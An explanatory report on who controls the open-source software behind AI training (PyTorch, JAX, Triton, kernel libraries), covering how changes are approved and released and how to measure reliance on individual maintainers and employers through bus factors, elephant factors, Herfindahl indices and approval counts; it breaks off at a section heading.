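# How few people and employers control PyTorch, JAX, Triton and the kernel libraries used in AI training

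## How a code change reaches a training run

AI laboratories build their training software on a handful of open-source projects. Anyone can read the code and propose a change, but only certain people can approve one. The best-known projects are PyTorch, which began at Facebook (now Meta), and Google's JAX, the frameworks in which researchers write models and the code that trains them. Beneath the frameworks are Triton, a language and compiler for GPU programs that OpenAI developed, and small libraries such as FlashAttention, which speeds up one compute-intensive operation. Competing laboratories often run the same code, so a mistake or sabotage in it could reach several of them at once. How many people could stop a bad change, and who employs them, depends on which layer of the software it is in and how it gets from there to a training run.

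### The layers of a training program

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The program computes the model's predictions for a batch of text (the forward pass), calculates how the error would change with each of the model's parameters (the backward pass), and adjusts those numbers slightly to reduce the error (the optimizer update). The framework runs this loop. On a large job, it also divides the work among thousands of GPUs, which have to exchange results at every step, and it uses a communication library such as NVIDIA's NCCL for the exchange. *R2CC* (2025) explains that such a library arranges the GPUs in rings or trees and passes chunks of data from one to the next.

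The arithmetic happens in kernels, small programs that each run one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a GPU or other accelerator. Writing a fast kernel is specialist work because the programmer has to plan around the chip's memory hierarchy and parallel units, a difficulty that *MultiKernelBench* (2025) stresses. NVIDIA supplies many ready-made kernels in libraries such as cuBLAS, for matrix multiplication, and cuDNN, for common neural-network operations. Specialists write others by hand, using NVIDIA's CUDA platform or newer languages such as Triton and JAX's Pallas.

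A compiler can also generate kernels from ordinary framework code. PyTorch users turn on its compiler with the function torch.compile, which *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) and *Optimus* (2026) both describe. One component, TorchDynamo, extracts the model's operations from the Python bytecode and records them as a graph. AOTAutograd turns this into a graph of more elementary operations, and TorchInductor groups those that can share a kernel and writes them as Triton code. Triton's compiler then produces the program that the GPU executes. A line of a researcher's Python can therefore pass through two projects with different maintainers before it runs. Compiled programs often mix kernels from several sources, and *PyGraph* (2025) notes that they can combine Triton kernels with others from cuBLAS and from CUTLASS, another NVIDIA library.

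Compilers have not replaced kernel specialists. *PyTorch: a reference language*, an essay on the project's documentation site (PyTorch, 2026), acknowledges that a compiler cannot easily guarantee peak performance for matrix multiplication and attention, the operation that relates each word of a text to the others. Engineers still use hand-tuned kernels for these two operations, which are the most important in the program.

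Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large run that used these layers together. The company ran 6,144 NVIDIA GPUs for 21.9 days to pretrain Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. Its in-house framework, Unicron, grew out of NVIDIA's open-source Megatron-LM. FlashAttention-4 computed attention, torch.compile fused many smaller operations, and NCCL moved data between GPUs. For one normalisation operation, switching from the kernel in NVIDIA's TransformerEngine library to the cuDNN version cut the time per step by 10%, because the TransformerEngine kernel had occupied so much of each chip that NCCL's kernels had to wait. Kernels also influenced the model's design. Earlier internal versions used attention heads of dimension 256, but during the move to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips the engineers found that FlashAttention-4 had a correctness problem at that size. They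 settled on 128, which more kernels supported, and saw no loss of quality in their experiments.

### From pull request to release

PyTorch publishes its process for accepting code changes. Anyone can edit a copy of the code and open a pull request, a proposal to merge the edit into the main code. PyTorch's governance rules require a public discussion first for substantial changes, such as those that break existing programs or remove a core feature. The maintainers of the relevant area can reject an idea during this discussion, before anyone has written code.

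Automated tests come next. A bot compares failures with those already present in the main code and ignores the old ones, as PyTorch developers explain in the forum thread *About PyTorch CI*. If a contributor lacks write permission, they assign a maintainer who can restart a test that failed by accident. The required checks have varied by area. Before PyTorch's *Add builds as required status checks* (2022), changes to the files that export models to the ONNX exchange format had to pass two checks, one on the contributor's licence agreement and one on code style. That commit added test builds to the requirements. A failed required check normally blocks a change, but PyTorch's *Bot commands* includes a force option for people who think a flaky test system caused the failure. They must give a reason, and the developers in the forum thread advise against using the option.

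Meanwhile, reviewers read the code. A reviewer who formally requests changes blocks the pull request, and PyTorch's *Pull request review etiquette* asks that reviewer to look again within 24 hours of the author's reply. The change can then merge "without further process" once one core or module maintainer approves it. A module is a part of the project with its own maintainers; core maintainers oversee all modules and can veto their maintainers' decisions. Review by an expert in the area is strongly preferred under the governance rules but not required, and the remedy they mention is that the expert may revert the change after it merges.

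PyTorch's merge bot checks permissions against a file of merge rules, which matches groups of files to the people whose approval counts. PyTorch's *Move merge rules to yaml* (2022) replaced a version in which a rule covering every file in the repository named four core maintainers. Another commit from the period, PyTorch's *Governance process been actualized*, made this file the authoritative list of maintainers because it "actually defines permissions".

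A code change involves four roles. The author writes the change, the reviewer comments on it, the maintainer has lasting responsibility for the code, and the holder of merge rights has technical permission to put the change into the main version. One person can fill several of these roles, and projects divide them differently. In vLLM, a popular program for running finished models, committers hold merge rights while a small group of lead maintainers sets strategy, according to the project's *Governance Process*. PyTorch once separated approval from merging. Only Facebook employees could complete a merge, so an outside contributor with an approved change contacted an on-call Facebook engineer, who merged it "with only cursory review", according to PyTorch's archived notes. A count of who merged changes in those years would therefore reflect which Facebook engineers were on call. It is better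 to count approvers, because approval is when someone with authority is supposed to have judged the code.

A merged change must then wait for a release. Every couple of months, the release engineers copy a version of the main code that has passed its tests to a separate branch, which then accepts mostly fixes. PyTorch's *Release Compatibility Matrix* requires the release team to review each fix proposed for the branch. The engineers build release candidates, test them for errors and lost speed, and publish the packages that users install. Problems with the test system can delay this process even when no one objects to the release. One such incident delayed the branch for version 2.10 in December 2025, according to PyTorch's *Release 2.10 Branch Cut Postponed to 10th Dec* (2025).

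Release managers can refuse a late fix or postpone a release, but they cannot review every change again. The schedule PyTorch (2026) announced for version 2.14 named three release managers and left about three weeks between the branch and the release. On release day, PyTorch (2026) reported that the version contained 2,995 commits from 487 contributors. For nearly all of those commits, the process did not require anyone to look at the individual change again after it was approved for merging.

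PyTorch "pins" Triton, meaning that it records the exact version it uses, and its release procedure calls for updating the pin at least a week before creating the release branch. One approved pull request in PyTorch therefore brings in everything that Triton's maintainers have merged since the previous pin. The PyTorch maintainer who approves it vouches for the combination of PyTorch and the new Triton version, but is unlikely to have read each of Triton's changes.

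### Into the laboratory's own copy

A laboratory can use new PyTorch code before its release by pinning a particular commit, but that code has not been through the release team's testing. It can also keep a modified copy of PyTorch and import changes when it wants them. In both cases, a new version affects the laboratory's training runs only after someone there adopts it.

At Reflection AI, a change had to pass several checks before it reached a training run. An automated suite compared kernels such as FlashAttention-4 with a plain PyTorch implementation of the same operation, in both the forward and the backward pass, on inputs that included extreme values. An update to any outside dependency also had to reproduce a stored set of correct outputs before it could enter the company's code. For a new kernel, engineers trained a series of models of increasing size and checked that the loss, the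 measure of error, did not materially change. Before a launch, they froze the code on a release branch, built one software image from it for every job and relaunch, and tested it at reduced scale. Each launch had an owner who tracked the changes, verified readiness and could hold back a change even if every upstream maintainer had approved it.

These gates probably catch many honest mistakes in arithmetic, but they did not keep out every upstream bug. Reflection AI began with version 2.27 of NCCL, in which a failed network card did not produce an error. A job that should have crashed instead hung until a timer in PyTorch killed it. Deliberate sabotage is even harder for such tests to catch, because code that returns the right numbers and also copies a password somewhere would pass a comparison of outputs. The freeze did not exclude all later changes either, since engineers added selected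 fixes to the release branch during the run. Few laboratories describe their private copies in this detail, so any estimate for the whole industry is uncertain.

### Two risks and two ways of counting

When the few people who understand a piece of code leave, bugs take longer to fix, and their successors have to approve changes without knowing why the code was written as it was. PyTorch (2026) updated its list of maintainers in June, and all five people listed for the module for sparse tensors (arrays that consist mostly of zeros) are labeled "emeritus". Core maintainers can still approve changes to that module, but they may not know the code as well as those five did.

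Because one approval is enough, a bad change can also get through if a tired maintainer misses a flaw, an employer or government pressures a maintainer to approve it, or an attacker takes over a maintainer's account. The merge bot accepts these approvals just as it accepts those given after careful review.

More approvers help against departures, provided that they learn the code. But each new approver, even one who never reviews anything, adds an account that an attacker can try to take over. As an invented example, suppose that each person who knows a module has a 20% chance of leaving within a year, independently of the others. The chance of losing all of them is 4% if there are two and 0.16% if there are four. Now suppose that each account with the right to approve has a 1% chance of falling into the wrong hands. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for *n* accounts, or about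 4% for four accounts and 18% for twenty. If the rules required approvals from two different people, an attacker would need two of the twenty accounts, and the chance would drop to under 2%.

The people who know the code and the people who may approve changes to it therefore have to be counted separately. The covering set is the smallest group of people whose approvals account for a stated share of merged changes, here 80%. Its size roughly indicates how many people do most of the reviewing, and so how much harm their departure would do. The permitted set is everyone the merge rules allow to approve changes, whether or not they do. If one maintainer approves 50 of a module's 100 merged changes and another approves 30, the covering set has two members, even if the merge rules list twenty people. Adding ten people who never approve anything would raise the permitted set to thirty and leave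 the covering set at two.

Projects have good reasons to let more people approve changes. PyTorch's *Add linalg related changes to merge rules* let linear-algebra experts at Quansight, a software consultancy, approve changes in their field alongside Meta's employees. This brought in people who knew the subject and reduced Meta's control over the module, but it also added accounts to protect. For the module that covers builds and automated tests, the rules that PyTorch (2026) published in May require a candidate to have made at least six commits, one of them in the previous six months. The current maintainers then vote, and any of them can block the appointment by objecting. These conditions test competence and some commitment, but they offer less protection against a patient impostor or the later theft of an honest maintainer's account.

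The arithmetic above also treated departures and account failures as independent, but among colleagues they are not. If eight of ten approvers work for the same company, one reorganisation can remove all eight, and an intruder in that company's systems may be able to reach all eight accounts.

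## Measuring how much a project depends on a few people or employers

Researchers usually measure a project's dependence on individuals by its bus factor, or truck factor, which is the smallest number of people who would have to leave (or be hit by a bus) before the project lacked the knowledge to continue. The American research nonprofit MITRE, in *Low-Maintenance Projects and Contributor Risk*, advises assessing employers separately, because a project with many contributors may still fall out of maintenance or change its licence if they all work for one organisation. The elephant factor and the Herfindahl index measure concentration among employers. The covering set applies a similar calculation to approvals.

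| Question | Measure | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| How many people could leave before most files had nobody who knew them? | Bus factor, by file authorship | Each file's history of changes |
| How few people do half of the work? | Bus factor, by share of contributions | Contributions per person |
| How few employers' staff do half of the work? | Elephant factor | Contributions per employer |
| How unequally do employers share the work? | Herfindahl index | Each employer's share |
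| How few people approve most changes? | Covering set | Approvals of each merged change |
| How many people could approve a change? | Permitted set | The project's merge rules |

### Who knows each file

Git, the version-control system behind these projects, records the author, date and files of every change (a commit). It does not record who understands the code, so an algorithm has to infer that. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, published the method that several later studies build on. They first discard documentation, examples and other projects' code, and merge the different names under which one developer appears. For each remaining file, they then give every developer a degree-of-authorship score:

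DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 FA + 0.164 DL − 0.321 ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number of changes by everyone else. The weights come from earlier experiments on how well programmers knew particular code. Because of the logarithm, the first few changes by other people lower the score more than later ones.

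The algorithm divides each score by the highest score for the same file. A developer counts as an author if the result is above 0.75 and the original score is at least 3.293. Avelino and colleagues chose these thresholds after inspecting 120 files from six projects. They found that 91% of the developers selected as authors were among the top three by number of lines last changed, according to Git's records.

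Suppose A created a file and has changed it 10 times, while B has changed it 20 times. A's score is 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 × 10 − 0.321 ln 21, or about 5.05. B gets no credit for creating the file but more for changing it, so B's score is 3.293 + 0.164 × 20 − 0.321 ln 11, or about 5.80. Dividing A's score by B's gives 0.87, so both count as authors.

Next, the algorithm removes the developer who is an author of the most files and counts the files that still have an author. It repeats this until fewer than half of the files have one. The bus factor is the number of developers removed. For example, suppose a project has ten files, and A is an author of files 1 to 6, B of files 5 to 8, and C of files 9 and 10. Removing A leaves only files 1 to 4 without an author, because B is also an author of files 5 and 6. Six of the ten files still have an author, so the algorithm continues and removes B,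 who has four files to C's two. Only C's two files now have an author, so the algorithm stops with a bus factor of 2.

Always removing the top author is a shortcut that can overstate the size of the smallest group whose departure would do the damage. Checking every possible group would avoid this error but soon becomes impractical, since 230 contributors can form about 114 million groups of four. *A Comparison of Three Algorithms for Computing Truck Factors* (Ferreira, Valente and Ferreira, 2017) tried an exhaustive algorithm on 35 projects. The algorithm finished on only one, which had 21 contributors, and was still running on the others after three days.

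### Results from other projects

Avelino and colleagues applied their algorithm to 133 popular projects on GitHub, the website that hosts most open-source code. They started from the 100 most popular repositories in each of six programming languages and filtered out those with the fewest developers, commits or files. More than 60,000 people had contributed to the remaining projects, but 45 projects (34%) had a bus factor of 1 and another 42 (31%) had one of 2. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57. Git scored 12, and V8, Google's JavaScript engine, scored 11.

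The bus factor can miss a project's dependence on one employer. V8 has one of the highest scores in the sample, although a single company runs it. Company backing may even raise the score, because paid engineers can each look after part of the code. In V8, 75% of developers counted as authors of at least one file, compared with 23% in the median project, and several other projects with a high share of authors also had company backing.

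A bus factor can depend more on which files are counted than on which formula is used. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, had a bus factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues included its thousands of installation recipes, which anyone can contribute. Without the recipes, the figure was 2. They also left drivers, the code for particular hardware devices, out of their Linux analysis. Anyone who measures a training library has to decide how to treat copies of other projects stored in its repository and files that repeat nearly the same kernel for different chips. The algorithm gives every file equal weight, so a rarely used utility counts as much as the kernel that computes attention in every training step.

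Larger samples give even lower bus factors. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) reports a bus factor of 1, meaning that one developer made at least half of the commits, for 96.48% of 189.9 million projects. The share was 90.15% before names and addresses belonging to the same person were merged. Most of these repositories are presumably personal projects, so they are a poor benchmark for a framework with hundreds of contributors.

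*Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) uses a stricter cutoff, 80% of commits, and reports a bus factor of 212 for gdk-pixbuf, a library that loads images. That is nearly four times the figure Avelino and colleagues gave for Linux. Bus factors from different studies are comparable only if the researchers used the same formula, cutoff and selection of files, so these figures don't show that gdk-pixbuf has more indispensable experts than the kernel.

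### Checking the results with developers

Avelino and colleagues used the public issue trackers of 114 projects to ask developers about the algorithm's results, and received usable answers from 62 projects. Developers in 49 projects, or 84% of those with clear answers, agreed at least partly that the algorithm had found the main authors. Developers in 30 projects agreed at least partly that losing those people would put the project in trouble, while those in 27 disagreed. In 21 of the 27, developers said other people could take over. The algorithm seems better at finding the main authors than at predicting what would happen without them.

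Developers on nine projects rejected the formula's list of main authors, and on six of those projects they replied that others were now responsible. The formula gives a change from ten years ago the same weight as one from last week, so a founder who wrote most of the files can remain at the top of the list long after leaving.

Ferreira and colleagues compared Avelino's algorithm with two others. One, by Valerio Cosentino and colleagues, divides the knowledge of a file among developers according to their shares of its commits. The other, by Peter Rigby and colleagues, draws random groups of developers and tests how many files would be abandoned if each group left. For 35 projects whose developers had stated the bus factor, Avelino's algorithm matched the stated number exactly in 71.4% of cases, Cosentino's in 68.6% and Rigby's in 34.3%.

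These figures overstate the accuracy of Avelino's algorithm. For 27 of the 35 projects, the developers' answers came from Avelino's own survey, and in 20 of those the developers had accepted the algorithm's number. The projects' leading developers did validate every answer, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, but people who see a plausible number may accept it when they would have given a different one unprompted. Ferreira and colleagues asked an open question for the other eight projects, and the algorithm's estimate didn't match the developers' answer for at least three. One was Symfony, a web framework whose developers put its bus factor at 15, at least four people away from the estimate.

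Avelino's algorithm was also less accurate for projects with a higher true bus factor. It was right for all 20 projects with a bus factor of 1 but for only about 30% of the 13 projects with a bus factor between 2 and 5, so it is more reliable for a small kernel library than for a framework the size of PyTorch.

The 50% cutoff has weak support too. Ferreira and colleagues tried cutoffs from 10% to 100% and found that 50% matched the developers' answers best, but in many of those answers the developers were endorsing results that a 50% cutoff had produced. Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues surveyed 269 engineers for *Bus Factor In Practice* (2022), and most thought that a project would be in trouble before 20% of its files had lost their authors. With a 20% cutoff, the ten-file project above has a bus factor of 1, because A's departure alone leaves four files without an author.

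### Knowledge that a count of commits misses

A person who reviews every change to a file but never edits it can never count as one of its authors. With FA and DL both at zero, their score starts at 3.293, the minimum for authorship, and falls below it as soon as anyone else changes the file. This is a serious gap for projects whose senior maintainers spend more time reviewing code than writing it.

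Jabrayilzade and colleagues, some of whom worked at JetBrains, revised the bus factor score to count code reviews and meetings as well as commits. The engineers they surveyed ranked commits as the most important way to create and share knowledge, followed by code reviews, with meetings well behind. The revised score gives a review half the weight of a commit and adds some credit for meetings, and each contribution loses half its value in about five months. The team tested the score on 13 JetBrains projects against estimates from 14 engineers who had worked on them. It differed from the engineers' estimates by 5.46 people on average, compared with 5.80 for Avelino's algorithm.

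Both errors are large, given that the median bus factor in Avelino's sample was 2. Most of the projects had hardly any review data, so the result does not show that reviews carry little information. Engineers named the key people in eight projects, and in seven of these the two algorithms produced identical rankings, mainly because there was so little review data. A fair test would need projects that record nearly all their reviews.

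Counting commits also favors people who make many small changes. If an engineer creates a file with a difficult kernel and later improves it twice, and a colleague then makes 15 separate corrections to its formatting, the colleague scores about 5.40 and the engineer about 3.83. Because the engineer's score is only 71% of the colleague's, the engineer who designed the kernel no longer counts as one of the file's authors.

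A newer score, the degree of expertise, uses the number of lines a developer has added and the time since their last change. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, give the formula as:

DOE = 5.28223 + 0.23173 ln(1 + Adds) + 0.36151 FA − 0.28761 ln(Size) − 0.19421 ln(1 + NumDays)

Adds is the number of lines the developer has added, Size is the file's length in lines, and NumDays is the number of days since the developer last changed the file. For example, the creator of a 1,000-line file might have added 800 lines but not changed it for two years, while a colleague added 200 lines and last changed it ten days ago. The creator scores about 3.93 and the colleague about 4.06, so recent work slightly outweighs having written most of the code here.

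*Knowledge Islands* (2024) describes a tool that combines this score with Avelino's procedure for removing authors. An earlier study found that this combination gave more accurate results. *Bus Factor Explorer* (Klimov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2024) describes another public tool, which maps a repository's files and simulates what would happen if chosen developers left. Neither the newer score nor Avelino's counts reviewing.

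Code written by AI makes authorship a weaker sign of knowledge. Cury and Avelino assumed that developers learn less from code they paste in than from code they write. In a simulation on 24 popular repositories, they removed each developer's credit for a fixed share of the lines added in 10% to 50% of that developer's files. They based that share on ChatGPT conversations that developers had linked in their source files by November 2024. Most of the scenarios measurably changed the expertise scores or the bus factor. The simulation shows that these measures are sensitive to the problem, but it doesn't show how much knowledge a particular team has lost.

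### Dividing the work among people and employers

A simpler kind of bus factor ignores files and adds up contributions. CHAOSS, a project that publishes standard definitions of open-source metrics, now calls this version the contributor absence factor. *Contributor Absence Factor* gives an example with eight people who made 1,000, 433, 343, 332, 202, 90, 42 and 33 contributions. The top two made 1,433 of the 2,475 contributions, which is more than half, so the factor is 2. The calculation is easy to check and works for comments or documentation as well as commits. But it has the same weakness for small changes, because an engineer who splits a piece of work into ten commits gets ten times the credit of one who submits it whole.

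The elephant factor, named after the elephant in the room, applies this calculation to employers. It is the smallest number of companies whose employees together make half of the contributions. If the eight numbers above belonged to companies, the elephant factor would also be 2. A low number means a few companies dominate. CHAOSS's *Elephant Factor* mistakenly says in its introduction that a high factor indicates reliance on a few companies, but its formula and worked example are correct.

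If four employers contribute 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the work, the elephant factor is 1, because the largest contributes more than half. It would also be 1 if the largest contributed 51% or 95%. A small shift near the halfway mark can change the elephant factor from 2 to 1, as when shares of 49%, 26% and 25% become 51%, 25% and 24%.

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, avoids such jumps. It is the sum of the squared shares. For the four employers it is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42. The index would be 1 if one employer did everything and 0.1 if ten employers had equal shares. Competition authorities usually square percentages instead of fractions, which turns 0.42 into 4,200.

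Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of employers, which is the number of equally large employers that would produce the same concentration. Here it is 1 ÷ 0.42, or about 2.4. The project has four employers, but the work is about as concentrated as if two or three shared it equally. In the pair of examples near the halfway mark, the effective number changes only from 2.7 to 2.6. For a project with shares of 95% and 5%, it is only 1.1. The elephant factor is easier to explain, but the index is better for comparing projects or following one over time.

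Both measures depend on the period they cover. CHAOSS warns that an elephant factor calculated over a project's whole life may misrepresent how diverse its contributors are now. In PyTorch's case, the early years at Facebook could hide a later spread of the work to other companies. A recent window, such as the past twelve months, is therefore more informative. Both measures also require data on who employs each contributor, and CHAOSS's *Practitioner Guide* cautions that email addresses reveal this only imperfectly.

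### Applying the sums to approvals

To find the covering set, one can rank people by the number of merged changes they approved and add up from the top until the total reaches 80%. If the eight numbers in CHAOSS's example were approval counts, with one approval per change, 80% would be 1,980. The top three people would account for 1,776 and the top four for 2,108, so the covering set would have four members. The contributor absence factor for the same data is 2 rather than 4 only because its cutoff is 50%.

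When some changes have more than one approval, one should choose the person with the most approvals, set aside every change that person approved, and recount before choosing the next. Suppose A and B both approved the same 60 changes out of 100, and C approved the other 40. Recounting after choosing A leads to C, and together they cover all 100 changes. Without the recount, A and B would come first, though they cover only 60. Like Avelino's removal of top authors, this shortcut can occasionally return a larger group than necessary.

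A and C were enough to let every change through, which matters if the concern is careless or compromised approvers. If the concern is departures, the covering set exaggerates the damage when several people regularly approve the same changes. If A left, for example, B would still know the 60 changes they had both examined. The exaggeration is small when nearly every change has a single approver.

Once each approver is matched to an employer, the elephant factor and the Herfindahl index can be calculated in the same way. If four maintainers gave 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the approvals, with one approval per change, the covering set has three members. But if all except the third work for the same company, that company gives 80% of the approvals. The elephant factor is then 1, the index is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the effective number of employers is about 1.5. CHAOSS's measures of organisational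 diversity include each organisation's share of merges and reviews. To gauge influence, CHAOSS also counts the employees each organisation has in maintainer roles and on steering committees and governing boards. This second count can reveal power that rarely shows up in approvals, such as the right of PyTorch's core maintainers to veto a module maintainer's decision.

Approval counts, like commit counts, don't reflect how much each change matters. Approving a new pinned version of Triton, which brings in all of that version's changes, adds as much to a PyTorch maintainer's total as approving a spelling correction. Weighting approvals by the number of changed lines would give the most weight to bulk reformatting and almost none to a one-line update of a pinned version. It is better to compute the covering set separately for the most important files and check whether it is smaller than the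 set for the whole project.

Automation also makes these measures harder to interpret. *chaoss metrics in 2026* (2026), a critique of CHAOSS's definitions, argues that counts of commits and reviews were informative because each one used to take a person some effort. A project with one attentive maintainer now gets the same contributor absence factor as a project whose only maintainer left long ago, if the departed maintainer's account still merges changes automatically. The elephant factor becomes noisier as AI agents submit work that has no meaningful employer. Approvals are harder to inflate than commits when the merge rules name who may give them, but a named maintainer can let an agent use their account, and the record will look the same. A person with a large share of the approvals may therefore be a very diligent reviewer or someone who has stopped reading the code.

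## Collecting the data and matching contributors to employers

To apply these measures to a real project, an analyst chooses a period and a set of files, exports the commits and reviews, merges the different names each person uses, removes bots, assigns each contribution to an employer and reports how much remains unassigned. The order matters because, for example, many people commit from both a company address and a personal one, and the analyst must match the two before using the company address to identify the employer for commits made from the personal one.

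### Choosing and exporting the records

Twelve months of data is usually enough to even out the effects of holidays and release deadlines. The most important files for AI training are those for the compiler, GPU kernels, backward pass and communication between GPUs. Mobile phone support and documentation can be left out. It is best to choose the files before calculating anything.

CNCF, the foundation that hosts the server-management software Kubernetes, leaves directories of vendored code (code copied in from other projects) out of its statistics because many commits there only add outside libraries. That makes sense for counting authorship, but approvals of updates to vendored copies, like approvals of new Triton versions, should be counted separately.

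GitHub stores approvals separately from Git's history. Slides by the compiler company Embecosm (2025) give a one-line command that uses GitHub's command-line tool to list a project's closed pull requests with their dates and comments. The tool can also export reviews. Closed pull requests include rejected ones, so the analyst has to check the list against the changes that reached the main code.

### Merging one person's identities

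Git records whatever name and email address a programmer has set on the computer they are using, so someone with a laptop and an office machine may look like two people. Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects*, analysed PyTorch, Google's older framework TensorFlow, and Transformers, a library of pretrained models from the company Hugging Face. They linked entries that shared a name or an email address and treated each linked group as one person. This reduced the count of PyTorch contributors up to September 2022 from 3,434 to 3,058. Three reviewers who checked the result found six errors.

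Missed matches make a project look less dependent on individuals than it is. If one person made 60 of 100 commits, the bus factor by share of contributions is 1, but it may rise to 2 if those commits are split evenly between two names. False matches have the opposite effect. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* reports that, across many projects, merging everyone who shared a name or address, directly or through a chain of others, combined about three million identities into one, because strangers use the same placeholders. The default identity "Your Name" alone had 9.1 million commits. Within a single project, such an entry usually belongs to one person, and an analyst can often work out who it is.

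Linking commits to people through their GitHub accounts is safer. *Evolving Collaboration, Dependencies, and Use in the Rust Open Source Software Ecosystem* (2022) describes looking up the GitHub account for each commit email address. If someone hides their address, the username can be read from the substitute address GitHub provides. The method doesn't detect when one person has several accounts. For code hosted elsewhere, *gambit* (2021) presents a tool that needs only names and email addresses.

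Approvals need less identity merging because reviewers approve changes through GitHub accounts. The analyst still has to match those accounts to the names in the commits, both to find employers and to detect when the author and the approver are the same person.

### Removing bots

Bots update dependencies, run tests and copy code between systems. Osborne and colleagues removed 1.78% of PyTorch's commits and 28.20% of TensorFlow's because bots had made them. The busiest accounts are worth checking by hand, since 23 of the 100 most prolific identities in the World of Code, a collection of public repositories, were bots, placeholders or names tied to a single machine.

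Automated reviews also need to be removed, because counting them could put a piece of software into the covering set. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopted coding agents.

Synchronization bots are harder to handle because they publish changes that people wrote elsewhere, as when Google synchronizes JAX or Meta imports changes to PyTorch. Removing the bots' commits from the data would also remove those people's work. If a commit still names its original author, that person should get the credit. Otherwise, the commit belongs in a separate category for synchronized changes with unknown authors.

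### Finding the employer at the time

A company email address is usually the best evidence of a contributor's employer because it is attached to the commit. But in Osborne and colleagues' data, addresses identified employers for only 37.0% of PyTorch contributors and 9.2% of Transformers contributors. Many employees use personal addresses. Git also doesn't check addresses, so someone who forgets to change the setting after leaving a job can keep committing with the old employer's address.

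GitHub profiles fill some of the gaps, but they are self-reported and normally show only the current employer. Suppose a developer makes 80 commits from a personal address while working for company A, then moves to company B and makes 20 more. A script that reads the profile afterwards credits all 100 to B. To avoid this, the analyst needs to compare the date of each commit or approval with the dates of each job.

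Osborne and colleagues checked the employers of everyone with at least five commits and searched the internet for missing ones. Against this checked data, their automatic labels were right for 83.9% of commits to PyTorch, 92.0% to TensorFlow and 39.5% to Transformers. When someone had used both company and private email addresses, the researchers assigned all of that person's commits to the company, which would wrongly include any made before the person was hired.

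Finding one person's employers took up to ten minutes. At that rate, checking all 3,058 PyTorch contributors could take about 510 hours, but checking a covering set of 50 people would take just over eight. An analyst with limited time should start with the people who approve the most changes.

Some projects keep their own lists matching email addresses to employers for gitdm, a tool that Jonathan Corbet and Greg Kroah-Hartman created to count contributions by company. CNCF's list includes old addresses, and volunteers and staff research missing entries through search engines, LinkedIn and commercial databases, but CNCF describes it as "never complete". In a 2022 change to the list for QEMU, an emulator, a maintainer had to ask a developer whether commits from his personal domain should count as Facebook's or his own. A measure of an employer's potential influence should count such commits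 as the employer's, even if the developer wrote them at the weekend, because the company can still put pressure on him.

The Linux Foundation, which hosts PyTorch, runs the LFX Insights dashboards. LFX's *Work history & Affiliations* explains that the system links contributors to their verified accounts and compares the dates of their contributions with their work history. Contributors can correct the resulting affiliations. According to the Linux Foundation's *Learn About LFX Data*, the employment dates come from LinkedIn, so a missing or outdated entry can put work under the wrong company. The Linux Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a goal of at least 90% correct data and acknowledges that some affiliations are wrong.

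Compiler developers reported larger errors in the forum thread *LFX Insights available for LLVM, Rust, Swift, and other compilers* (2025). One pointed out that the dashboard treated two bots as human members of the LLVM organisation and also assigned it people without a known employer, which made LLVM look like the largest contributor to its own compiler project. Another reported that the dashboard showed only a third of the commits they had found by searching for their organisation's email addresses.

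The LFX dashboard's definitions are also too broad for measuring control. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation* page lists 39,981 contributors to PyTorch, while Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 4,651 people who have made commits. LFX counts people who only open issues or comment on code as contributors. It treats anyone who has merged or closed another person's pull request as a maintainer, so its list of maintainers can't replace the list of people permitted under a project's merge rules.

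Outsiders also cannot use LFX to calculate the covering set by employer. It offers no direct data export, and Váncsa told developers of the cloud software OpenStack in *Upcoming metrics dashboard changes* that LFX hides individuals' employers for privacy reasons. CHAOSS's *Organizational Diversity* warns that publishing such measures can violate privacy or break data-protection law. Analysts who build their own list can reduce that risk by publishing only totals for each employer and keeping contributors' names private.

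### Why the result is a range

Suppose a project has 1,000 commits in the chosen period. Of these, 400 carry a company's email address, 350 carry personal addresses and 250 come from a synchronization bot. The company's share depends on what the analyst assumes about the last two groups:

| Assumption | Calculation | Company's share |
|---|---|---|
| Only commits from company addresses are the company's | 400 ÷ 1,000 | 40% |
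| The same, but leaving out the bot's commits | 400 ÷ 750 | 53% |
| The bot's commits are the company's too | 650 ÷ 1,000 | 65% |
| All the commits are the company's | 1,000 ÷ 1,000 | 100% |

The data so far are compatible with any share from 40% to 100%. Reporting a single figure would hide this range, and the choice of figure can change the conclusion, since the elephant factor is at least 2 at 40% but 1 at 53%. Without the bot's commits, the Herfindahl index could range from 0.28, if every commit from a personal address came from a different employer, to 1. The effective number of employers is therefore between 1 and 3.5.

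Dropping every commit without a known employer is not neutral. Only the 400 commits from company addresses would remain, and the company's share would be 100%. This method assumes that people with unknown employers are spread across employers like everyone else, but staff at some companies may use personal addresses much more often than staff at others.

Research can narrow the range. Suppose the analyst finds that company employees wrote 200 of the 350 commits from personal addresses, people elsewhere wrote 100, and the other 50 remain unattributed. Suppose also that the project's documentation confirms that the bot publishes only the company's internal work. The company then has at least 400 + 200 + 250 = 850 commits and at most 900, or between 85% and 90%. This range still assumes that the analyst identified employers correctly.

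A published result should separate volunteers from people whose employer nobody could find. CNCF uses separate labels for independent developers, developers whose employer researchers couldn't find, and developers not yet mapped to an employer. It also calculates its Kubernetes statistics in three ways, with unmapped developers listed individually, grouped by email provider, or combined as "Unknown". Counting an email provider group or "Unknown" as a company would create an employer that doesn't exist, and in the example above, "Gmail" could become the project's second-largest contributor.

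### Commits that distort the count

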